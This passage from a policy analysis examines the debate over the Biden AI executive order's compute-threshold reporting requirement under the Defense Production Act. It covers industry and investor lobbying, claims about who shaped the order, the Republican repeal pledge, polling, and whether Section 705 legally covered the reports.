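- adopt a consistent way of measuring training compute, for which CCIA and SIIA recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers.

SIIA's comment also suggests that BIS's January survey asked about more than the three subjects listed in the order. SIIA wanted companies to be able to give fuller answers about when they would pause development and what role outside evaluators played in their decisions. It also warned that the survey's benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities, would become outdated.

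The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, criticized the rule's design more than its purpose. It agreed that the government would benefit from information about the AI industry, but argued that training compute was a poor measure of danger because a smaller model could perform better and pose greater risks. It wanted BIS to choose models by their performance instead. It also asked for different treatment of open-source projects, since it may be unclear who owns or possesses a model that many people developed together.

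Groups concerned about AI safety supported the rule. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) endorsed the reports but urged Congress to give them a clearer legal basis by authorizing them explicitly. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, asked BIS to collect more information about red-teaming, give employees a confidential way to report concerns, and create a registry of AI chips.

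### What the AI companies said

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reviewed the comments from leading AI developers, the companies most likely to have to report, and found that none objected in principle to mandatory, ongoing reporting (Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). He supported the rule himself, but his description of what the companies wanted is consistent with the trade associations' comments.

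Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the data. OpenAI went further and asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available.

Bullock was not surprised by the lack of opposition, since the companies had already made voluntary commitments. Mandatory reports would still have been a significant change, because BIS would have decided what had to be disclosed instead of the companies.

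When the order came out, Google's spokesperson did not comment, according to the Press Herald. Microsoft's spokesperson declined to comment but pointed to congressional testimony by its president, Brad Smith, who had supported having an independent government body license AI, a far stricter measure than anything in Section 4.2. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a post in which chief executive Sam Altman supported regulating established companies with powerful models but warned governments not to damage competition.

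Google and Meta both belonged to NetChoice and CCIA, which took very different positions, so membership does not show what either company thought. NetChoice said in its April comment that its views did not necessarily represent those of its members. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed a critical letter to Biden that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organized in November 2023.

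### Andreessen Horowitz

Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had accused large AI companies of self-interest before Biden issued the order. In July 2023 he called some supporters of regulation "bootleggers", after the smugglers who profited when the United States banned alcohol. He argued that they were exploiting other people's genuine concerns to win rules that favored themselves (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*).

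The firm raised this concern about competition in its letter to Biden about the order. The signatories included LeCun, Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral, Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify and the programmer John Carmack. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told reporters that mandatory reports would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He and Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, also feared the order would affect open-source developers.

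The letter falsely stated that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which is that people cannot fully see how an AI model reaches its conclusions. Casado and Carmack both later admitted that this was untrue, and Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. The problem matters to the case for reporting because developers who cannot inspect a model's reasoning must rely more on tests such as red-teaming to find out what it can do.

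Ben Horowitz, the other founder, campaigned in Washington in early 2024, meeting lawmakers and White House officials. He told Axios that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning companies had shaped the rules for their own benefit (Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024)). His examples included the order's approach to open-source software. Critics saw NTIA's study as a first step toward restricting open models, which could shut out smaller companies and academics.

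In July 2024, the administration concluded that it did not need to restrict open models for the time being (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*). The decision did not rule out later limits, but it weakened the claim that the order was designed to suppress open-source AI.

Horowitz also objected that the reporting requirement's compute threshold would be too difficult to enforce. He proposed instead that thousands of independent validators authenticate digital content. This could help people identify fake images or text, but the government would not learn from it who was training a powerful model or how well they protected it.

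In late 2023 he had also written that the firm would donate only to political candidates who shared its views on technology, and he opposed "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D", according to Chatterjee and Bordelon. The order set its compute threshold in FLOPs (floating-point operations), so his objection applied to the reporting requirement as well as to other proposals to regulate models by size.

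In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz published their "Little Tech Agenda", which described bad government policy as the greatest threat to startups, and announced that they would support Trump. Their reasons included the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency companies, its proposal to tax unrealized capital gains (increases in the value of unsold assets) and its approach to AI. The reporting requirement was only one part of that approach, so their endorsement is weak evidence of how much the requirement mattered to them.

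Andreessen Horowitz was also opposing other AI rules. In August 2024, the firm wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. It argued that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's technological lead (a16z, 2024).

Despite the firm's criticism of big technology companies, Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement with Microsoft's Brad Smith and Satya Nadella on 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024, in *AI for Startups*). They called for collaboration between large and small companies.

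Andreessen later claimed that Biden officials had told him they wanted to control AI by working closely with two or three companies and shutting out the rest through regulation. Altman disputed this, saying he had attended meetings with the administration and other companies but had never heard anyone propose such a plan, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. Both men had a stake in the question, since Andreessen invested in startups and Altman's company could have benefited from the alleged plan. They may also have been describing different meetings.

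### The dispute over who shaped the order

Critics of the order also argued that wealthy donors concerned about AI safety, and the companies they had invested in, had influenced its contents. Much of the evidence came from Politico. Shortly before Biden signed the order, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI research at think tanks and for technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy's main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization was closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has focused heavily on catastrophic risks from AI.

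Open Philanthropy had given $15.5 million in 2023 to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the government, for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend it. He also served on a trust that oversees Anthropic, and Moskovitz had invested in the company. Open Philanthropy had earlier given OpenAI $30 million.

The critics in that article were not conservatives opposed to regulation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the donors were distracting Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also feared that licensing would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. OpenAI's Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

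In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order, including the reporting requirement. According to *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, Best of AI's summary of the article, Politico drew on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. In a passage that Liberty Nation quoted, the researcher argued that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions itself.

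RAND did not deny its involvement. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND's purpose was to conduct research and share its expertise with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). He had told Politico in October that strict rules prevented donors from influencing RAND's conclusions.

Conservatives used these reports to attack the order. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), an opinion article in The Federalist, accused groups funded by Open Philanthropy of creating a "pipeline" into the administration for effective altruists. Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, two days after BIS published its proposed rule. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, he asked RAND to explain its role and identify the employees who had worked on the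 order.

Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. If so, RAND's advice probably influenced the order. But Alstott made those recommendations in public testimony, and the overlap does not show that a donor or AI company told him what to recommend.

Cruz also made two factual errors. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although Moskovitz and Tuna funded it. He also suggested that the reporting requirement covered every company considering an AI model, when it applied only to very large models with potentially dangerous abilities. He then accused the administration of using AI regulation to censor Americans.

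Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that such rules would help the largest companies. He argued that requirements aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs on rich developers and so give exempt startups an advantage. Moskovitz said he would give any profits from his Anthropic investment to his philanthropic work.

Levine's argument applies better to the reporting requirement than to licensing. Few companies would have had to report, and OpenAI and Anthropic both asked BIS to ease or limit their obligations. But some critics feared the reports would lead to licensing, which could have benefited large companies. Alstott had circulated a licensing proposal to congressional staff in April 2023, but Biden did not include licensing in Section 4.2.

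The fellowships also did not reliably control policy. Mike Rounds was one of the first Republican senators to object to Biden's use of the DPA, even though his office had a fellow from the Open Philanthropy-funded program.

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser who had publicly defended the use of the DPA, came from a Georgetown University research center that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Matheny had hired him into the White House, but Georgetown continued to pay his salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

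The Examiner acknowledged that these ties did not prove that donors had dictated his views. Its main example of his influence was restrictions on chip exports to China, not the reporting requirement. Matheny had left the White House in June 2022, sixteen months before Biden signed the order. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

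## How did repeal become a Republican campaign promise?

Donald Trump promised to cancel the order at a campaign rally in Iowa on 2 December 2023, less than five weeks after Biden signed it. In July 2024 the Republican Party put the promise in its election platform. By then, supporters of repeal argued that Biden had exceeded his powers, that the order would burden business, and that it would push AI in a left-wing direction. The first argument was mainly about the reporting requirement, which neither Trump's pledge nor the platform mentioned.

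### The rally in Cedar Rapids

Trump spoke in Cedar Rapids while campaigning for the Iowa caucuses (Barton, 2023, *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*). He said that if he won, he would "cancel" Biden's order and, on his first day in office, ban the use of AI to censor Americans (Washington Examiner, *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*).

Trump's stated reason for promising to revoke the order was censorship. The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order* quotes him as saying in the speech that Biden's homeland security secretary had just admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against Americans for their political speech. The Washington Examiner reported this as Trump's claim without confirming it, and quoted the secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, only as saying that AI was on the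 "right path" to addressing its risks.

Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* pointed out that Biden's order did not deal with social media moderation, apart from a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content. Canceling the order would not have stopped officials from using AI to monitor speech. Trump could have banned that use of AI and kept the reporting requirement.

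Trump pledged to repeal the order before Republicans in Congress had developed their legal objection to it. He made the pledge four days before Nancy Mace's first hearing on the order and eleven days before Cathy McMorris Rodgers criticized Biden's use of the DPA.

### Who wrote the platform

In May 2024 the Trump campaign and the Republican National Committee named three people to lead the platform committee. Randy Evans, a former ambassador, became executive director. Russ Vought, Trump's former budget director, became policy director, with Ed Martin, who led the conservative group Phyllis Schlafly Eagles, as his deputy (RNC, 2024). Vought and Martin both had ties to Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump term, according to ABC7 News' *Trump is trying to distance himself from Project 2025*.

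Trump's campaign closely controlled the text of the Republican platform. Trump advisers Chris LaCivita and Susie Wiles wrote in a memo that the platform should reject "any special interest influence", according to WHYY's *Trump team plans to pare down Republican Party platform ahead of convention*. Vincent Haley then oversaw the small team that wrote it, and Trump edited the result, according to WBUR's *How Trump's values became the Republican party platform* (2024). Haley, a speechwriter, and his colleague Ross Worthington had produced most of the campaign's policy statements, according to Axios' *Trump's new policy wonks are proteges of Stephen Miller and Newt Gingrich* (2024).

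Committee members had little chance to change the platform. Organizers took away their phones before showing them the text, and Trump told them by phone that they would pass it quickly. They approved it within hours, by 84 votes to 18, according to The New York Times' *How Trump Dominated His Own Party on a New G.O.P. Platform*. Trump had dictated parts of it himself, but it is unclear who wrote or suggested the passage on AI. Members had to accept or reject the whole platform, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on AI.

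The committee approved and released the platform on 8 July 2024, and *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech* (Leighton, 2024) reported the release the next day. The convention in Milwaukee formally adopted the platform on 15 July. TIME mistakenly gave the release date as 8 June.

### The wording on AI

The Republican Party (2024) platform covers AI policy in two sentences under the heading "Champion Innovation". The party promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". It offered "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in the order's place.

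The platform's complaint that the order hindered innovation matched trade groups' and investors' earlier objections to the burden on business. The platform did not identify which provisions hindered innovation, and it promised to repeal the entire order, including parts that Republican critics had praised, such as hiring more AI experts for the government.

The platform also gave no examples of left-wing ideas. The most likely targets were the order's provisions on discrimination and civil rights. According to The Washington Times (2024), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute later predicted Republican resistance to "woke AI", by which he meant technology policy that prioritizes diversity, equity and inclusion. This complaint fits the reporting requirement badly, because Section 4.2 concerned matters such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

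The passage does not mention executive overreach. In the preceding item, on cryptocurrency, the party accused Democrats of an "unlawful" crackdown, but it did not call the AI order unlawful, as Mace had in March. Supporters of repeal made that argument themselves. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, was among those who argued that Biden had applied the DPA too broadly.

People with any of these complaints could support repeal without agreeing on what was wrong with the order. Repeal was also easy to carry out, since a president acting alone can revoke a predecessor's executive order. But revoking the order would leave the DPA unchanged, and the platform did not promise to narrow Section 705, so a later president could try to use that section to require AI reports again.

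The reporting requirement was one of the parts of the order whose repeal would matter most to companies. An unnamed trade association source told Nextgov/FCW, in a report carried by Defense One, that many of the order's deadlines had already passed and that, apart from the continuing DPA reports, the effect of repeal would "likely be inconsequential". Divyansh Kaushik, by then at American Policy Ventures, noted that agencies would need new rulemaking to undo any rules they had completed because of the order. This would not have protected the reporting requirement, because BIS had not yet proposed its rule.

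Neither the party nor the campaign clarified the promise. Defense One reported that the national committee did not explain why it wanted repeal or which AI policies it supported. Fortune reported that Trump mentioned AI once in his 92-minute convention speech, to say how much electricity it would need.

### Investors and J. D. Vance

Technology investors had access to Trump in the weeks around the platform's release. He attended a fundraiser at the investor David Sacks's San Francisco home, and in June he said that "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million, according to TIME.

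Ben Horowitz read the platform's promise aloud on the podcast in which he and Marc Andreessen endorsed Trump, and said "that sounds like a good plan to me". He added that they had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner, Fortune reported. The investors had lobbied Trump and liked the result, but this does not show that they caused it, because Trump had made the pledge seven months earlier and for a different reason.

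Andreessen's objections went further than the platform. Fortune (2024) reported that he said the order would create "an OPEC of AI", meaning a cartel of large companies. He also claimed that Biden officials had threatened to classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had once done with nuclear physics. Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department no power to classify research or to decide who could own a computing cluster.

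Vance, an Ohio senator and former venture capitalist, became Trump's running mate on 15 July, a week after the committee approved the text, so his selection cannot explain the promise. But he shared the investors' concern about competition. At a Senate hearing that month, he warned that "preemptive overregulation attempts" would entrench the existing technology companies. He also thought open-source AI could counter political bias, which linked the complaint about competition to the one about free speech.

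But he was not a reliable ally of the industry. Earlier in 2024 he had praised Lina Khan, the Biden appointee whose agency was suing some of the largest technology companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*.

### Plans for a replacement

Trump's allies were also drafting an order to replace Biden's. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) described a draft that would have started several large military technology projects and ordered an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". It would also have created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect AI systems from foreign adversaries.

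The draft therefore kept some form of safety evaluation but moved responsibility for it toward the industry. The newspaper's account does not establish whether developers would still have had to send their results to the government. More military spending on AI would probably have benefited defense contractors such as Anduril and Palantir, whose executives had ties to the party.

The draft's status was uncertain. A person familiar with it told The Washington Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit run by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute said it did not coordinate with any campaign and that the draft was not its official position. Trump's campaign pointed to an old statement that only Trump or his authorized staff could announce policy. The Heritage Foundation was separately drafting AI proposals for Project 2025, including limits on China's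 access to the technology.

### Reactions to the promise

In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, which Defense One carried, Thierer called the platform "an unsurprising response" to Biden's attempt to exercise "so much unilateral authority over AI policy". He said the order had politicized AI and derailed bipartisan progress in Congress. The order may have hardened Republican opposition, but Mike Rounds was still working with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation in January 2024.

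Carl Szabo of NetChoice told TIME that repeal would be "good for Americans and innovators" because the order led officials to create complex burdens for small companies. He did not single out the reporting requirement, which BIS later estimated would apply to no more than 15 companies.

Two former White House advisers who had worked on AI policy for Biden responded to the pledge on 22 July. In *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency*, Nelson and Fields-Meyer (2024) called it "a campaign promise to Big Tech" and summed up its message to the public as "You're on your own". They warned that people would lack protection if an AI system denied them health care, employers used AI to monitor them, or someone made fake nude images of them.

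Most of these harms had nothing to do with the DPA reports, but Alondra Nelson and Ami Fields-Meyer mentioned fears that AI could help people engineer dangerous biological materials, one of the subjects of red-teaming under Section 4.2. They also objected to plans by Trump's allies to let the companies that profit from AI judge its safety. Fields-Meyer defended the requirement more directly to TIME, saying it should worry Americans if the campaign regarded national security safeguards as "radical liberal ideas".

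Kaushik wanted the government to keep collecting information because Congress would need it to write good laws. This was a useful reply to Republicans who said Congress rather than the president should regulate AI. The reports could also have helped lawmakers decide whether regulation was necessary, although the DPA's confidentiality rules would have limited what BIS could share publicly.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that voters in both parties wanted safety legislation. TIME noted that repeal might have little immediate effect on national security because most leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May to share safety test information with governments. That promise was voluntary, so companies could legally withdraw from it.

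Some supporters of repeal wanted to keep part of what Biden had started. After the election, Thierer told Fortune (2024) that many people inside and outside government wanted to save the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST to study and test advanced models. Some technology companies and think tanks were asking Congress to make the institute permanent before Trump took office.

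### What voters thought

Pollsters asked about AI testing and about repeal, but the question closest to the reporting requirement was in a poll taken shortly after Biden signed the order. The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters* reported an online poll of 1,132 registered voters, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. It found that 69% supported the order, including 64% of Republicans. The most popular provisions included testing requirements and one that the institute described as preventing companies from training powerful models "without Americans' knowledge". That description was misleading, because companies reported to the government in confidence.

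The same poll found that 71% thought testing and monitoring of large training runs was important and should be stronger, while 10% thought such requirements restricted companies too much. The institute campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, and the wording of its questions may have favored that result.

Its poll in late June 2024 again combined several ideas in one question. TIME reported that half of voters wanted the United States to impose "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" so that no country could build a powerful AI system, while 23% preferred to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China. A person could have supported mandatory safety reports without wanting to stop powerful AI, so the 50% figure is a poor measure of support for the reports.

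The following month, the institute polled nearly 1,000 people online about Trump's promises. Only 43% of Republicans favored repealing the order, about 20 points more than among Democrats, according to *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson 2024). Some of the other 57% may have been unsure rather than opposed.

Respondents also chose among broad policies for a second Trump term. Among Trump voters, 31% wanted rules "as strict as possible", 44% wanted to remove barriers but add regulations to ensure AI is safe, and 3% wanted to remove all regulation. The middle option was compatible with repealing Biden's order and replacing it with other safety rules.

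The University of Maryland's CISSM, a center for security studies, found in 2024 that 81% of Americans supported government testing of AI programs before use and 77% supported audits afterward. In a later survey, 74% wanted companies to disclose to the government how they had trained their decision-making AI. That requirement was similar in principle to Section 4.2, but it covered a different group of systems from the very large models in Biden's order.

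Republican delegates in Milwaukee who spoke to Broadband Breakfast for *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (2024) praised the plan to reverse Biden's order, but they also worried about privacy, misinformation and jobs, and wanted some protections. Patrick Wamhoff, a delegate from Texas, feared that AI could displace thousands of entry-level professionals and wanted a Trump administration to help retrain workers after mass layoffs.

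## Did the wording of the Defense Production Act cover these reports?

Section 705 was probably broad enough to cover most of the reports. It lets the president collect information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defense, and BIS had used it for decades to send companies mandatory questionnaires. The critics had a better case against the parts of the requirement that least resembled those questionnaires, especially the reports on whether a model could help people make weapons.

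### The two grounds for demanding information

Section 705 lets the president demand information either to enforce or administer the act, including the regulations and orders issued under it, or to study how well industry can support the national defense. The words "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" give him wide latitude in deciding what he needs for enforcement and administration.

To justify requiring reports as part of administering the act, the government must link them to something else the act lets it do. For example, if the president were considering a subsidy for a mine under Title III, he could ask mining companies how much they produce. Reports on AI could have helped officials decide whether to subsidize a certain type of model or give a defense contractor priority access to one. BIS did not announce plans to do either.

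Biden's AI order could not easily have served as the link between the reports and the administration of the act. Section 704 lets the president issue orders to carry out the act, so the administration might have argued that it needed the reports to enforce the AI order. But on that reading, a president could obtain any information he liked by first ordering companies to provide it, and the requirement that the information relate to administering the act would not limit what he could collect.

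An industry study is a simpler justification because the government only has to show that AI developers belong to the industrial base and that the reports concern what those developers can do for national defense. It does not have to be planning a contract or a subsidy.

The act's definition of the domestic industrial base includes companies that "would be reasonably expected to provide" materials or services for national defense, in peacetime as well as in war. A developer can therefore qualify without a government contract, which weakens the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's complaint about developers without one. The definition also supports Raimondo's answer to Obernolte that modern defense technology includes AI.

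The act also states a policy that defense agencies "should continuously assess" the industrial base in peacetime and in emergencies. That wording favors regular reports over a single survey. However, it tells agencies to evaluate suppliers, materials, skilled labor and technical staff, and does not mention whether products are safe.

### The definition of national defense

The act's definition of "national defense" includes protecting critical infrastructure, which means physical or "cyber-based" systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy or public health. It also includes homeland security, which the act defines to include preventing terrorist attacks and making the country less vulnerable to them.

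Supporters of the requirement could have argued that AI threatened infrastructure that already met the definition, such as power grids. A model good at finding software flaws could help an attacker disable a grid, and test results showing that ability would matter to the officials who protect it. It would have been harder to argue that the most advanced AI models were themselves critical infrastructure, because few essential services would have failed in 2023 if a chatbot had gone offline.

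An industry study, though, has to assess how well industry can support the national defense, so relevance to national defense is not enough. A model's ability to help a terrorist make a virus does not support that defense, so BIS needed a further argument to explain why it was collecting that kind of result.

In November 2023, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in a client alert, *The AI Executive Order*, that an executive order can bind private companies only if the president's power comes from the Constitution or from Congress. The firm set out the act's definition of national defense and asked whether the disclosures came within the president's authority, but did not answer. BIS had not yet named Section 705 as its authority, so the firm could not evaluate the bureau's later argument.

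### How BIS justified the reports

BIS explained its reasoning in the Federal Register when it proposed the permanent rule. It began with military uses. Manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were already using AI to make their equipment more accurate and maneuverable, and makers of satellites and radar were using it to filter out noise. BIS expected the largest models to improve such products further, and said it needed the reports to:

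- find out how many companies were developing these models, or had the hardware to do so, and decide whether the government should stimulate development;
- judge whether the models were reliable enough for military products, where an accident could injure or kill people;
- determine whether an enemy could disable or manipulate a model;
- prepare the defense industry for the possibility that foreign adversaries or terrorists would use the models to develop weapons.

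A military buyer would want to know most of these things. An air force considering putting a model in an aircraft needs to understand how the model responds to unexpected inputs and whether someone could tamper with it.

BIS used the last purpose to justify collecting test results on dangerous abilities. If developers reported that a model could help people make biological weapons, officials could decide whether to invest in countermeasures. This connects the test results to the defense industry's capacity, but only loosely. The government could use the same reasoning to demand a drug company's research on toxic compounds, because the results might show a need for antidotes.

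Neil Chilson raised this concern in March 2024, when he told Mace's subcommittee that the order offered "no limiting principle" on the use of the DPA. BIS's explanation six months later did little to provide one. The act limits how the president uses the information-gathering power but does not clearly limit which dangerous products he may ask about.

### Is the act only about production?

According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, Chilson argued that the act did not authorize Section 4.2 because it exists to protect industry's ability to supply what national defense requires, and nothing threatened the supply of AI. He said the United States led the world in AI and the White House seemed, if anything, worried about having too much of it.

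He was right that there was no obvious shortage, but Section 705 does not require one. When Congress wanted to require a shortage, it said so in the act. Title I requires a finding of scarcity before the president can control how a material is distributed to civilians, and the loan guarantees in Title III are meant to reduce current or expected shortfalls. The government may also need to study an industry to find out whether it has a shortage.

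Chilson's other reason was that the reports would not increase production. He said they would make companies produce only documents full of sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information. Every survey under Section 705 produces only documents, but the government can use the answers to learn, for example, whether enough companies make parachutes.

Adam Thierer argued that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by using a law meant to encourage production to curtail innovation. The Republican attorneys general had argued much the same in their February letter. But the act has always included restrictions. It forbids hoarding materials the president has designated as scarce, and it lets the president divert goods from civilian customers and block some foreign takeovers. Section 4.2 also did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model.

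Thierer and Chilson were more persuasive about the government's motives. The order counted a model as a dual-use foundation model only if it posed a serious risk, so it covered models because of the harm they could do, not their usefulness to the military. Near the end of the hearing, Chilson said that presidents had used the act for a wide range of technologies but never for "a regulatory purpose" like this one. This claim was narrower and easier to defend than the claim that the act covers only production.

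### Mehra's argument and the Reich case

The most detailed argument against the requirement came in January 2025, the month Trump rescinded the order. Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student and a fellow at the Mercatus Center, accepted in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025) that the "broad language" of Section 705 would give the president considerable discretion to make AI developers report. But Mehra argued that the president could use that discretion only for the act's main purpose, ensuring that goods and services critical to national defense were available.

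She supported this reading with the act's history. Eisenhower used it to expand mining for the national stockpile, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump and Biden to obtain vaccine materials during the pandemic. All of these involved physical goods and a crisis or a foreseeable military need. She wrote that AI was not in short supply, since the market had generated more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Biden's order.

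Mehra also argued that the order rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and algorithmic bias. But the passages she quoted on ethical development, content labeling and discrimination came from the introduction to the whole order. Section 4.2 dealt with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and the theft of model weights, and BIS had published its defense reasons four months before her paper.

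She applied the same strict standard to both parties. She thought Trump had exceeded the act in 2020 when he ordered meat-processing plants to stay open, and that Biden had done so in 2022 when he sped up the production of baby formula. Her reading of the act is therefore narrower than the one presidents have used.

Mehra based the legal test on a case about a different law, the Procurement Act, which gives the president broad authority over government purchasing. In 1995 President Bill Clinton cited that act to bar federal agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. Business groups sued and won. Under the test Mehra drew from the case, a president must show a clear "nexus", or link, between his order and the purposes of the law he cites. An AI order under the DPA would therefore need a concrete link to defense capabilities, a specific threat, and measures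 that met a tangible defense need.

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996) gives little support to such a demanding test. The court ruled against Clinton because his order conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act. The business groups had also objected that he made no findings connecting the order to lower procurement costs, but the court did not decide the case on that ground.

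The nexus test came from a 1979 decision, *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, in which the court applied it generously. The case concerned an order that made the government accept a higher bid if the lowest bidder had broken federal wage and price guidelines. This raised costs in the short run, but the court accepted that the order might slow inflation and so reduce costs later.

The D.C. Circuit was just as lenient in *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003). President George W. Bush had required contractors to post notices telling workers that they did not have to join a union. He justified this by saying that workers who knew their rights would be more productive, which would make government contracts cheaper to complete. The judges admitted that the link "may seem attenuated" and that someone could argue the opposite "with a straight face", but they still found the link close enough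 under what they called Kahn's "lenient standards".

BIS could have met that test. A model's reliability is more obviously connected to whether the military can use it than a notice about union membership is to the price of a contract. But none of these cases concerned the DPA, and a court might have been less generous in 2024, especially if it applied the major questions doctrine.

The Reich decision does help the critics on whether courts could review BIS's rule. The lower court had agreed with the government that judges could not review Clinton's order, partly because the Procurement Act gave him so much discretion, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling. Courts have since cited the decision when reviewing regulations that carry out an executive order, so the words "in his discretion" in Section 705 would not necessarily have protected the rule from a lawsuit.

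Mehra's proposals for a lawful order are closer to Biden's position than her criticism suggests. She thought courts would probably defer to Trump if he made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Section 4.2 of Biden's order already required companies to report how they protected their training runs and model weights.

She also suggested that the president could require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks on defense networks. This would have been much more intrusive than Section 4.2, which did not tell developers how to train anything. If the DPA allows such a requirement, it is hard to see why it would forbid requiring a report on tests that a company had already run. She therefore objected to Biden's reasons and the design of his order, not to mandatory disclosure under the DPA as such.

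### The defense from the Institute for Law & AI

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest outside defense in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a July memo for the Institute for Law & AI. They considered government oversight of advanced AI necessary and were looking for laws that could be used for it. They called the critics' public arguments "legally dubious".

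They argued that Section 705 might, at most, require the information to be relevant to national defense, and they thought the AI reports would probably meet that requirement. A White House science council had included "next-generation AI" and "safe and/or secure AI" in its 2022 list of technologies that could matter to national security, and the Defense Department was treating AI as critical.

They also rejected the distinction between production and safety, arguing that testing a product is as much a part of manufacturing as molding its parts. They cited as precedent a 2018 BIS study of suppliers for the Air Force's C-17 transport plane. The study devoted more than ten pages to the suppliers' spending on physical security and cybersecurity.

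The C-17 study is a good precedent for asking developers how they protect model weights, but a weaker one for asking for red-team results. A supplier's spending on guards and firewalls shows whether the Air Force can depend on that supplier, while a red-team test of whether a model can help make biological weapons shows what a user might do with the product.

Bullock and colleagues also expressed reservations in their memo. They noted that when President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he said that using Section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" in business. They acknowledged that Bush's statement had no legal force, but thought it showed how unusual Biden's "aggressive use" of the section was. They also found it unusual that companies would have to report indefinitely, because earlier surveys had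 described an industry at a single point in time.

They declined to estimate how likely the requirement was to survive a lawsuit, since no one had filed one and the outcome would depend on the details. They wrote two months before BIS published its proposed rule, so they could not assess the rule's explanation or quarterly schedule.

### The surveys the witnesses did not know about

The government had used the DPA to extract information from companies dozens of times before Biden's order, though Thierer and Chilson had told Mace's subcommittee that they knew of no such case. In a 2019 filing, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had completed over 60 industrial base surveys and assessments since 1986. In a 2022 filing, it put the figure at "nearly 100" in 30 years. The bureau did not explain the difference, and may have counted different kinds of study.

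The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) archived page *Industrial Base Assessments* lists 69 completed studies from 1986 to 2019. Nine examined whether imports threatened national security, leaving 60 others. The page doesn't show which of those used mandatory questionnaires, so it is better evidence of what the program studied than of how often BIS compelled companies to answer.

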